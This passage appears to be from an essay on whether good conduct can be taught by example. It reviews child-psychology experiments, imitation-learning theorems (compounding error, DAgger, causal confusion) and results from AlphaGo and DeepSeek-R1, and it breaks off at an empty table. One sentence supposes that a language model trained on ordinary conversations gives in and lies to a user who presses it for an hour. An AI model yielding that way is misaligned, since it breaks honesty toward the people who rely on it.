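Even so, the experiment is only limited evidence about the power of explained reasons. An appeal to empathy may work by making a child feel sorry for someone for a few minutes, without giving her an understanding she could apply elsewhere. Eisenberg and Geisheker measured one donation, so they couldn't distinguish between the two. Neither of these two studies compared the appeal with a generous example. They lend some support to Anthropic's case for explaining its reasons, but they don't test whether explained values hold up better under pressure.

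Their third study showed that a generous example can reduce children's giving. When 77 third graders watched adults who seemed either competent or incompetent, the competent adult made them more generous. Those who had watched an incompetent adult donate gave significantly less than children who had watched nobody. Children may want to resemble competent people, and perhaps see an incompetent person's generosity as another mistake. The adults in Bryan's work, like most in these experiments, were neutral or admirable strangers, so children may learn less from a generous person they look down on than these experiments suggest.

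### Example against reward

The most direct comparison of example with reward tested children's judgements instead of their behaviour. It used pairs of stories devised by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In one pair, reproduced in Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a boy breaks 15 cups by accident, while another breaks one cup when he climbs on a chair to sneak some jam. Children under six typically said that the boy who broke 15 cups was naughtier. Older children blamed the jam thief because of what he was trying to do. Piaget believed that children pass through stages of moral reasoning in a fixed order, from judging by damage to judging by intention.

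Psychologists who repeated this work found the shift at different ages. *子どもの道徳判断の発達と観察学習の効果に関する実験的研究*, a Japanese study of moral judgement and learning by observation, notes that researchers in Japan found it a year or two earlier than Piaget's age of nine, but that psychologists still accepted the general order. In 1963, Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald agreed that children usually shift from judging by damage to judging by intention, but argued that children learn these judgements from other people and that an experimenter could therefore change them in either direction.

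Bandura and McDonald first tested how each child usually judged stories. One group then heard an adult judge stories the opposite way, and received approval whenever they agreed with the adult. A second group heard the adult but received no approval. A third group heard no adult, and received approval whenever they judged a story opposite to their usual way. When tested afterwards, both groups that had heard the adult had changed their judgements more than the third group. Adding approval to the adult's example made little difference.

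Reward was at a disadvantage in the 1963 experiment, because a child who always judges by damage rarely says anything that would earn approval for judging by intention. Bandura and colleagues had already written in the Bobo doll paper that rewards can't influence behaviour that never occurs. The experiment therefore shows that example starts a new behaviour faster than reward does, but not that reward would be less effective at keeping the behaviour going once the child had tried it.

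Piaget's followers objected that Bandura and McDonald had changed children's answers but not their reasoning. In Piaget's theory, a stage is a way of understanding blame, so the child's explanation matters more than which boy she names. A child who hears an adult blame the boy who broke 15 cups might think the adult wants that answer. The objection is strongest for children who moved backwards, from judging by intention to judging by damage. An eight-year-old probably still understood intentions a few minutes later but went along with the adult.

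This objection also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about good conduct. The children may have learned only which answer to give, in which case they might give the next adult a different one. If they did change their minds, then example can worsen a child's moral judgement as easily as improve it. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that hearing an adult's verdicts is enough to give children sound moral judgement.

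Approval can influence giving when it comes from someone the child likes. *Training Charity in Children* (Bryan and Midlarsky, 1967) put 160 girls in the first to fourth grades through one of ten training programmes. The girls gave up the chance to win sweets when they had a warm relationship with the experimenter and she openly showed pleasure at the sacrifice. Neither warmth alone nor expressions of pleasure alone worked better than no training. The training also affected what the girls later donated anonymously, when they could no longer earn the experimenter's approval. Bryan and Midlarsky describe the girls as having temporarily taken on the norm.

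Children also take account of what happens to the demonstrator. In films Bandura made after the original experiment, an adult attacked the doll and then was given sweets, was punished or faced no consequences. Macmillan's *The Classic Bobo Doll Experiment* reports that children were much less likely to copy the attack if they had seen the adult punished. A parent could therefore discourage a child from following a bad example by showing that it leads to trouble. But the child may still remember how to do what she saw, and may copy it later if she thinks nobody will catch her.

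### Infants helping and parents sharing

An adult's example can affect whether children help others well before they can understand a moral lecture. *Modeling Prosocial Behavior Increases Helping in 16-Month-Olds* (Society for Research in Child Development, 2018) describes two experiments on 91 German infants. An experimenter was building a tower but couldn't reach three of the cups she needed. Some infants repeatedly saw another adult hand things to her, while others saw the adult fail to help. When the infants could help her themselves, nearly half of those who had seen helping did so, compared with only a few of the rest.

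The second experiment tested whether the infants were just copying the movement of handing something over. In one condition the experimenter reached only for nearby objects, which suggested she didn't need the distant ones, but the adult passed her those anyway. Infants were somewhat less inclined to copy this unnecessary help. They seem to have noticed whether the experimenter needed anything, which makes their behaviour look more like learning a goal than copying an action. The difference was modest, though, and the infants gave up nothing by passing someone a cup.

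Sharing is harder, because the child ends up with less. Ben-Ner and colleagues studied sharing in 147 children, almost all aged three to five, and their parents. Each child received six stickers and chose how many to give to another child they would never meet. Parents made a similar choice about sharing with an unknown adult. Some children then saw what their mother, their father or an unfamiliar adult had given, and chose again.

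Ben-Ner and colleagues proposed a simple mathematical account of how an example might affect the child. A child who gives *g* stickers after seeing her parent give *p* gets a total satisfaction of

*V*(*g*, *c*) − α|*g* − *p*|

*c* is what she has left for herself, and *V* measures how much she values both giving and keeping. The second term is a penalty for differing from her parent, and α > 0 measures how much she minds differing. A child who would have given one sticker should give more after seeing her father give three. But the penalty applies equally to giving more than he did, so a child who would have given five should give fewer.

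The children's choices broadly fitted this account. Those who had first given more or less than half their stickers moved closer to what the adult had given, and responded about as much to an unfamiliar adult as to a parent. An adult's example therefore made some generous children less generous, even though nobody had urged them to keep their stickers.

There was almost no correlation between what parents and their children gave before seeing each other's choices. By age three, children have watched their parents for years, so if that example had a lasting effect on generosity, we might expect more generous parents to have more generous children. A single choice about stickers is a crude measure of generosity, and a weak correlation could easily go undetected. Even so, one demonstration changed children's choices within the experiment, while years at home had no visible effect on the same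 task.

Fathers gave more when they knew their child would see the choice, as did parents whose children had been generous to begin with. These parents were deliberately teaching by example, which makes studies of ordinary families harder to interpret. If parents set a better example for children who are already generous, a link between generous parents and generous children doesn't show that the parents caused their children's generosity.

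A parent's influence may depend on where the family lives and how old the child is. Blake and colleagues (2016) studied children in India and the United States, with parents as the demonstrators, and found that in India the parent's influence increased with the child's age. Parents in both countries believed that their children learned sharing from them.

### How well the effects last and carry over

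*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) is the largest summary of this research, covering 88 studies with 25,354 participants. It found that people who had seen somebody help were more helpful afterwards, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had watched a good example would be more helpful than one who hadn't about 62% of the time. An effect of that size would be useful in a classroom, but many people still do nothing after seeing a good example.

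The effect was larger in samples with more women or girls, when the demonstrator received a reward for helping, and when participants could help the demonstrator and not just a third person. The last difference suggests that part of the effect may come from wanting to repay or please someone kind. But the effect was also stronger when the demonstrator had helped other people than when the demonstrator had helped the participants themselves, which is the opposite of what simple gratitude would produce. UT Austin News' *Cooperation Can Be Contagious Particularly When People See the Benefit for Others* reports that the effect was largest in Asian countries, followed by Europe and then North America.

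Jung and colleagues found that the result held up against experimenter bias, the risk that researchers' expectations influence what participants do. They also discuss publication bias, a more serious worry for a literature that goes back to the small experiments of the 1960s. If journals accepted studies in which example worked and researchers left the failures unpublished, the true average is smaller than 0.45, though probably still above zero, since so many different experiments found an effect in the same direction.

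Example therefore works fairly well when judged by whether people copy it. Children and adults who watch someone help or give are more likely to do so themselves, including when the demonstrator has left the room. But in most of the experiments with children, the outcome is a small donation from prizes the child won minutes earlier, soon after watching an adult donate from identical prizes. The child has a very clear hint about what to do and gives up only a few stickers or certificates.

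The evidence on transfer is more encouraging than in the puzzle-box experiments. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, people who had seen someone help went on to help in different ways and to help different recipients. Haesung Jung and colleagues think this happens because observers adopt the demonstrator's goal of caring for others and find their own ways to pursue it. That would be the kind of emulation that matters most for good conduct. However, a good mood or a reminder that helping is an option might have the same effect, and that effect could wear off within hours.

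One small experiment suggests that the demonstrator's manner may matter for transfer. In *The effects of prosocial modeling on young children's nurturing*, some children watched an adult take care of someone affectionately, some watched care without the affection, and others watched neutral behaviour. All three groups then took care of a "sick" child about equally often, so the demonstration of caretaking had no measurable effect on how often children did it. The children who had seen affectionate care showed more nurturing behaviour in general, but they displayed almost no affection themselves, although they could have copied it directly from the adult.

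Far fewer experiments have tested retention. Rushton's is the best evidence that the effect lasts, because the adult's behaviour still affected children eight weeks later. White (1967) found less support in *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children*, which tested children privately, immediately after the demonstration and again several days later. When the stakes were reasonably high, children who had only watched an adult give were not significantly more generous than children who had seen nothing. White considered this a needed correction to the research on example.

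Children may be more likely to keep giving if they have first given alongside the demonstrator. In *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior* (1966), Rosenhan and White reported that the children who gave when alone were mainly those who had already given while the adult was there. The practice may have helped them, or the most generous children may have given on both occasions. In *Some Origins of Concern for Others* (1968), Rosenhan reviewed further experiments and concluded that practising voluntarily with the demonstrator had a stronger effect than only watching, whose effects he called statistically significant but "quite weak." Children of eight or nine commonly took on the norm of giving, but five-year-olds rarely did, although they could easily drop a certificate in a box. Rosenhan suspected that children need a certain level of cognitive and emotional development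 before they can adopt another person's generosity as their own.

The evidence is thinnest on whether good conduct learned from example holds up under temptation or pressure. White's result suggests that watching someone give has less effect when giving requires a larger sacrifice, so conduct learned this way may not survive temptation. However, Rosenhan found that adolescents who had watched someone defy authority for a good cause were more likely to defy authority themselves. Example can therefore encourage people to stand up to pressure, but these adolescents were still copying the person they had watched.

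Some evidence suggests that adults can learn a costly preference from someone else. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People usually reject offers that cheat them but rarely reject offers that unfairly favour them. Participants first played for themselves, then made decisions on behalf of a "teacher" and learned after each one what the teacher would have preferred. When they played for themselves again, participants whose teacher disliked all unfair splits were more likely than before to reject splits that unfairly favoured them. Participants whose teacher minded only being cheated showed no such change.

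The participants gave up real money, but less than a dollar on any one offer, and they played the same game throughout. They also received feedback on every decision, which is closer to correction than to example. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* called the evidence incomplete and criticised the statistics. The experiment shows at most that people can learn to follow a standard that costs them money if someone repeatedly tells them what it is.

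In the sticker experiment, the generous children who gave less after seeing a less generous adult failed a very mild form of the test of resistance, since nobody had laughed at them or offered them anything. The children who had split their stickers equally did not shift towards the adult in this way. They may have been following a rule that everyone should get the same. If so, a rule they already held protected them from the adult's example better than generosity alone protected the others.

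## Mathematical results on learning from demonstrations

Most of the experiments on children recorded a single choice, or a handful, soon after an example. An artificial agent may have to make thousands of choices in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. If researchers specify what such an agent observes and how it trains, they can prove how far its behaviour might diverge from the demonstrator's. These proofs are about programs, not children, but they address whether copied behaviour stays reliable over a long series of choices, which the experiments barely tested.

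### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a self-driving car acts *T* times in a row, where *T* is the *horizon*. At each step it observes a situation *x* and takes an action *u*. The demonstrator chooses actions using a policy π\*, and the learner uses a policy π. Behavioural cloning trains π to match π\* on the demonstrator's drives. The *error rate* ε is the chance that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations in those drives. Developers can estimate it from drives kept out of training.

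A low ε means that the learner usually acts correctly where the demonstrator went. But one mistake might take the car onto the hard shoulder, where the demonstrator never drove. No recording shows the view from there, so we can't predict from ε what the car will do next. It may well make another mistake and end up somewhere even less familiar.

A car with an error rate of 1% has a 0.99 to the power *t* chance of getting through *t* steps without a mistake. Over a horizon of 100 steps, at least one error therefore occurs in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of runs. If the car gets every step after its first mistake wrong, it averages about 37 wrong steps per run, which is the sum of its chances of being off course at each step. If it instead returned to the demonstrator's route immediately after every mistake, it would average one wrong step. The error rate ε is the same in both cases, so a test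 on held-back recordings would give the same result.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of following π for *T* steps. Then

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

In a task of *T* steps, let ε be the learner's average chance of a mistake per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters. The learner is in those same situations until its first mistake, so the chance that it ever makes one is at most *T*ε. A mistake can spoil at most *T* steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most *T*²ε. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the expected number of spoiled steps.

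For the car above, the bound is 100 wrong steps, but it makes only 37 on average because its mistakes are spread evenly. Since ε is an average over all the steps, a car that always gets the first step wrong, and would get the other 99 right on the demonstrator's route, also has an error rate of 1%. Without recovery, that car gets all 100 steps wrong. So nobody can lower the bound without assuming more about the task or the learner.

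### Correcting the learner in its own situations

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects demonstrations in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

1. The demonstrator drives, and developers train a first policy on the recordings.
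2. The learner drives, and developers record every situation it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The demonstrator states what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Developers add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional version, the demonstrator does some of the driving in the early rounds, because a poor learner spends much of its time in situations a better one would never encounter.

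DAgger changes what ε measures. It is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, so it still applies after a mistake. To bound the cost, imagine handing control from the learner to the demonstrator one step earlier each time, until the demonstrator drives the whole route. Each change replaces a single action. Let *c* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. The *T* changes together then account for at most *cT*ε:

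*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *cT*ε

If the demonstrator could recover from any mistake within a few steps, *c* stays small however long the task is, and the damage grows only in proportion to *T*. But if one wrong turn can send the car over a cliff, *c* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is again quadratic in *T*.

The remaining question is whether training can make ε small in the learner's own situations. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds (a number roughly proportional to *cT*), at least one of the trained policies does nearly as well in its own situations as the best single policy available does across all the situations collected. The guarantee is weak if no available policy can handle all of them.

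"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. Ordinary cloning didn't improve as the demonstrator drove more laps, because the laps were similar and never showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a near-optimal planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed how to get free.

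The program learning to play Mario got stuck because the demonstrator never did, so it had no examples of how to get free. The same could happen with conduct. If good conduct includes putting things right, a flawless example leaves out part of it. For instance, a parent who never loses their temper never shows a child how to apologise for losing it.

Roboticists still use DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. It requires a demonstrator who can answer questions throughout training. It also goes beyond teaching by example, because the demonstrator responds to what the learner did, much as a parent corrects a child. DAgger's better bound therefore supports combining example with correction.

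### When the length of the task stops mattering

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that cloning suits long tasks badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They studied cloning that minimises −log π(*u* | *x*), the *logarithmic loss*. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

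*J*(π\*) − *J*(π) ≤ 8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

*J* now counts reward instead of cost, and *R* is the most reward a whole run can earn. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the learner loses at most 14% of *R*. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so this percentage is the same whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

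The older analysis counted the learner's wrong steps and multiplied by the damage each could do. Foster and colleagues instead counted the runs in which the learner differs from the demonstrator at any point. The learner loses at most *R* in reward on each of those runs and nothing on the rest. Each demonstration also tests a candidate policy over a complete run, so a policy that would deviate somewhere in 10% of runs has about one chance in 38,000 of matching all of 100 demonstrations, however long they are.

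The car with the 1% error rate still goes wrong in 63% of its runs, but the theorem implies that a modest number of complete demonstrations would have shown that its policy was flawed, so that training could choose a better one.

The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the demonstrator exactly. The total reward must also have a fixed ceiling, as when a long proof is graded only as right or wrong. If every step earns its own reward, *R* grows with *T*, and the loss grows only in proportion to *T*. The learner must use the same parameters throughout a run, as language models do, rather than learn a separate policy for each step. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the guarantee weakens, and halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations.

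Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, questioning the demonstrator brings no general improvement over plain cloning. This does not contradict DAgger's success in the two games, because the learners there almost certainly did not meet the first condition. They were simple linear controllers that worked from image features, while the demonstrator in Mario could read the game's internal state and simulate the future.

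In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same kind of neural network as the demonstrator. The learner's shortfall did not grow when they increased the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in a walking simulation and an Atari game, but it grew when a small language model had to close longer sequences of brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, which makes the |Π| term larger.

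### Why continuous actions are harder

A driver choosing a steering angle has infinitely many options, unlike a language model choosing the next token from a fixed list. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with infinitely many options of this kind, a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in *stable* systems, where the effect of a small nudge dies away quickly. The systems in the proof remain stable under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator never acts at random and responds smoothly to changes in the situation. Yet for some of these tasks, any learner that also responds smoothly can end up with errors that grow at least as fast as 1.05 to the power *T*, up to a ceiling, where *T* is the number of steps. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200.

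The proof uses two possible worlds that differ only in what happens when the learner drifts in a particular direction. The demonstrator never drifts that way, so recordings from the two worlds look the same. The learner drifts slightly because its training is imperfect, and it has to use one policy without knowing which world it is in.

In one version of the construction, a learner that otherwise matches the demonstrator can choose only one number, *a*, which sets how strongly it responds to the drift. Each step multiplies the drift by 1.5 + *a* in the first world and by *a* − 0.875 in the second. Choosing *a* = −1.5 removes the drift in the first world but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. The best compromise, *a* = −0.3125, increases the drift by about 19% per step in both worlds, to more than 5,000 times its original size after 50 steps. Doing nothing would be safe,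 because both worlds are stable, but the learner would no longer be imitating the demonstrator.

This is consistent with the 2024 theorem because the two results measure mistakes differently. Foster and colleagues count each action as either matching the demonstrator's or not. A language model can pick exactly the right token, but a car that should steer 3 degrees might steer 3.01. By their measure, the car makes a mistake at almost every step, so their bound still holds but guarantees nothing useful. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the size of each error and show that even tiny errors can grow. Rounding the steering angle to the nearest degree would restore a fixed list of actions, but the rounding errors can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) develops guarantees that account for this error when cloning with rounded actions.

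The exponential result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't try out actions. It also means that testing a policy on recordings can be misleading. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult system, a cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-back recordings fell. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, found a related problem in robots. The settings of the controller that carries out the policy's commands affect how much errors grow, so the policy's error on recordings can't by itself show which settings are safest.

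Ordinary cloning can avoid exponential growth in error if the demonstrations vary enough to show how the demonstrator responds to small deviations. Action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time, also avoided it in the simulations. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid it on some tasks.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives another explanation of why chunking helps. Over *T* steps, the errors of a policy that looks only at the current situation can grow as 2 to the power *T*. With chunks of *k* actions, the bound grows as (*k* + 1) to the power *T*/*k*. For 20 steps and chunks of four, that is roughly a million without chunking and 3,125 with it, ignoring constant factors. A policy that decides at every step, using situations from a few steps earlier,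 gets exactly the same improvement. The benefit therefore seems to come from basing actions on situations the robot was in before its latest errors, rather than from making fewer decisions.

### Demonstrators who sometimes slip

The theorems so far compare the learner with the demonstrator's recorded behavior, but a teacher may want to pass on what they would do at their best. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who follows a good policy but takes an action from some other source with probability η at each step. The learner tries to match only the good policy.

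When demonstrators sometimes slip, the number of recorded demonstrations a learner needs can provably grow exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Runs without slips become very rare in long tasks. If a demonstrator slips on 5% of steps, about one run in 170 is free of slips over 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 over 200 steps. If the learner can instead act and ask the same imperfect demonstrator about each situation it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows no faster than roughly the square of the horizon. The main results assume that the learner knows how often slips happen and what they look like. A further result drops this assumption for demonstrators whose underlying policy involves no randomness, provided slips aren't too common.

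Sriraman and colleagues also tested language models on adding 31 numbers in modular arithmetic and on mathematical word problems. When they made the teacher model's answers noisier, a student that received feedback on its own attempts did much better than one that only copied recorded answers. With less noise, the two did about equally well.

Most parents slip, so this is a more realistic picture of moral example than a flawless demonstrator. But it covers only slips that the learner can separate from the underlying policy. A father who is honest except when he is tired could perhaps answer his daughter's questions well the next morning. If he sincerely thinks it is fine to lie to ticket inspectors, his answers will reflect that belief however often she asks.

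### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also predict the demonstrator's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light and the braking nearly always occur together in the recordings, a cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of what causes it.

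Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 steps and the driver brakes for 50 of them in a row, for a pedestrian. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is already on misses the first step of braking and continues for one step too long, an error rate of 0.2% on the recording. When the policy drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun, and the car hits the pedestrian.

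Removing the dashboard from the camera image would solve the problem, so a learner can do worse with more information. De Haan and colleagues showed this in several games and control tasks by adding the previous action to what the learner observed. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match learners without it, and some never did. In the game Pong, they were better at predicting demonstrations held back from training but scored worse when they played.

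The paper also cites driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without it, but when driving, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common version of this failure the copycat problem, in which a learner with access to the recent past repeats its previous action.

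De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could act on any subset of its inputs, to separate the causes of a demonstrator's actions from things that merely accompany them. They then let it try different subsets and favoured those that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator also worked in those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed. In the Atari games, only reward helped. A little experience of the consequences of its actions can therefore give a learner information that is hard to get from demonstrations.

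Researchers haven't found a general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a "standing hazard" and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. It also reports that some researchers dispute the diagnosis and think the failures happen because the learner's actions change the situations it meets, rather than because of confusion about causes. The two explanations overlap. For example, the brake-light policy is nearly perfect on the demonstrator's drives and fails only when the learner controls the car.

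Causal confusion could easily affect conduct. The girl in the shop example sees on walks with her father that he always stops just before he gives a coin. If she learns to give whenever he stops, she will look generous every time they go out together, but she will walk past without giving when she is alone because he isn't there to stop.

### What the theorems promise about conduct

All these theorems compare the learner with the demonstrator. Most of them hold for a broad range of cost functions, so one could choose a cost function that counts lies or broken promises. A good bound would then guarantee that the learner tells few more lies than the demonstrator, but not that either tells few. If a salesman lies to one customer in fifty, a perfect clone does the same, and by the theorem's standard this is complete success. Foster and colleagues state that their demonstrator need not be optimal.

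The bounds also concern averages, so a learner could satisfy one and still do something terrible on rare occasions. (A different kind of theorem directly limits how likely dangerous events become.)

The theorems' most important assumption is that the learner works in the same environment as the demonstrator and starts from the same range of situations. DAgger also trains the learner on situations it reaches through its own mistakes, but those still arise from the same task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that can stop when the environment starts to behave differently. Stopping may be safer than carrying on, but the learner still doesn't know what to do. Inferring the demonstrator's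 goal could help the learner act in new situations, though many goals fit the same behaviour.

Of the four tests of transmission, the theorems mainly cover copying, over much longer stretches than any experiment on children. They give good reason to expect that a capable learner with enough varied demonstrations can reproduce good conduct reliably in familiar conditions, but they offer no such assurance for transfer or resistance. For example, a language model that has learned honesty from ordinary customer conversations may face a user who spends an hour pressing it to lie. If no demonstration included anything like that, a low error rate on ordinary conversations does not limit how often the model gives in.

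## Is imitation an efficient way for artificial learners to start?

The theorems about cloning compare a learner with its demonstrator, so they don't show how well the learner would have done without one. Engineers often use demonstrations because they expect that the learner would otherwise learn very slowly or not at all, and for many tasks simple arithmetic supports this expectation.

### Finding a reward by chance

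Suppose a robot has to carry out ten steps in the right order. It has four possible actions at each step and earns a reward only if it gets all ten right. There are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or 1,048,576, so a robot that acts at random needs about a million tries on average to earn its first reward. At one try a minute, that takes about two years. Every try until then scores zero, so reinforcement learning has no rewarded actions to strengthen.

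Suppose a robot can try a million different sequences of actions, and only one of them earns a score above zero. One demonstration shows the robot that whole sequence. Picking it out from the million takes about 20 bits of information, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The score from a random try provides only about 0.00002 bits on average, because it is almost always zero.

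The robot can benefit from imperfect copying. If copying gives it an 80% chance of taking the right action at each step, it completes all ten steps in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its tries. It still fails too often to be much use, but it now earns a reward every nine or ten tries instead of every million, so reinforcement learning can improve it from there.

The argument is weaker if rewards come more often. A robot rewarded for each correct step would need only about 40 random guesses, four for each step. But whoever sets those rewards has to know the correct steps, and could often just show them to the robot.

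Trying things at random can also be dangerous. Rats learn what to eat by tasting unfamiliar food, as Rogers (1988) explains in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, and some swallow poison. A rat that copied an older rat's diet would run less risk, but it would miss new foods.

### When copying pays

Rogers used a simple model to show that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off. The environment in the model has two possible states, and each favours a different behaviour. Some animals find out the current state for themselves, at some loss of fitness. Others avoid that loss by copying a random member of the previous generation, but what they copy may be out of date because the environment sometimes changes.

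Say that knowing the right behaviour is worth 1 point more than guessing, and that finding it out costs half a point. An animal that explores for itself then gains 0.5. If a share *p* of the population copies, the average copier gains

(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

where *u* is the chance that something disturbs the environment in any one generation. Let *u* be 0.1. The first copier gains 0.9, because everyone it could copy has checked the environment for itself. Copying therefore spreads. But as it spreads, more animals copy other copiers and pick up older information, and if everybody copied, the gain would fall to zero. The spread stops when 89% of the population copies. At that point a copier gains 0.5, the same as an explorer, so the average animal is no better off than before anyone copied. Later researchers named this result Rogers' paradox.

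The paradox also appears when people can copy an AI system. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated a population with an AI system that learned from everyone and that anyone could copy without penalty. The population was still no better adapted than one in which everyone explored alone, because easy copying reduced the number of people exploring.

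Rogers' copiers never check whether what they copied works. The tutorial *Model 19* describes "critical learners", who copy first and experiment only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. In simulations, critical learners outcompete both pure copiers and pure explorers. Developers follow the same order when they train an agent first on demonstrations and then by reward.

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) tested many more strategies through a computer tournament that offered €10,000 for the best one and drew 104 entries. Each entry controlled simulated agents that could learn up to 100 behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round, an agent could try out a new behaviour at random, observe another agent, or use a behaviour it already knew, and only the last option earned a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings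 left more offspring.

Strategies that relied heavily on copying did best, which surprised the organisers. Copying took as much time as experimenting and was less accurate. In the first stage, 53% of copying attempts taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it had observed one it already knew. Even so, the winning entry learned almost entirely by copying, and gave older information less weight. When Rendell and colleagues altered this entry to learn only by experimenting, it came last among the ten finalists.

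Copying worked because most agents used the best behaviour they knew. An agent that observed them chose from behaviours that others had already selected, while an agent that experimented got one at random. In simulations without this selection, copying did badly.

The winning strategy could take over a population, but a population that used it did not do especially well. Strategies that did well in the tournament tended to earn less when every agent used them, because heavy copiers depend on others to discover new behaviours.

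*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries, in which agents could also spend time improving a behaviour they knew. Copying was still the most efficient way to learn. Simple copying did particularly well once agents had already improved the available behaviours a great deal. A language model at the start of pretraining is in roughly this position, with centuries of other people's discoveries to copy.

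People don't seem to follow this theory closely. Children copy useless actions on puzzle boxes, but *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* notes that participants in laboratory experiments consistently copy less than they should.

### Go with and without human games

The best-known training record is now about nine years old and seems to count against starting with imitation. It concerns AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained early versions to imitate moves from 100,000 games by strong amateurs, then had the program play against itself. One of these versions beat the human champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

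AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself, without human games. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that it played 4.9 million games in three days and overtook its predecessor in 36 hours. In a match between the two, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, according to DeepMind (2017).

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. A player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of games. With a gap of 1,446 points, the weaker program should win about one game in 4,000.

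Human games weren't necessary, since a program trained without them became much stronger than an earlier one that had learned from them. We can't attribute the whole difference to the lack of human games, because the two programs also differed in design. The earlier program had already surpassed the best human players, so learning from people had not limited it to their level.

Go also avoids the problem that the ten-step robot faced. Every game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a useful result each time. Programmers can write down the rules exactly, and a computer can lose millions of games without hurting anyone. A robot learning to handle a kettle has none of these advantages.

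### Reasoning models with and without demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar comparison for language models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models from the same pretrained base. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format. For DeepSeek-R1, they began with a few thousand demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated between reward and demonstrations.

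The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics contests, the American AIME and the Chinese CNMO, and the score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. Newer models score far higher, but these results are useful because they cover each stage.

| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
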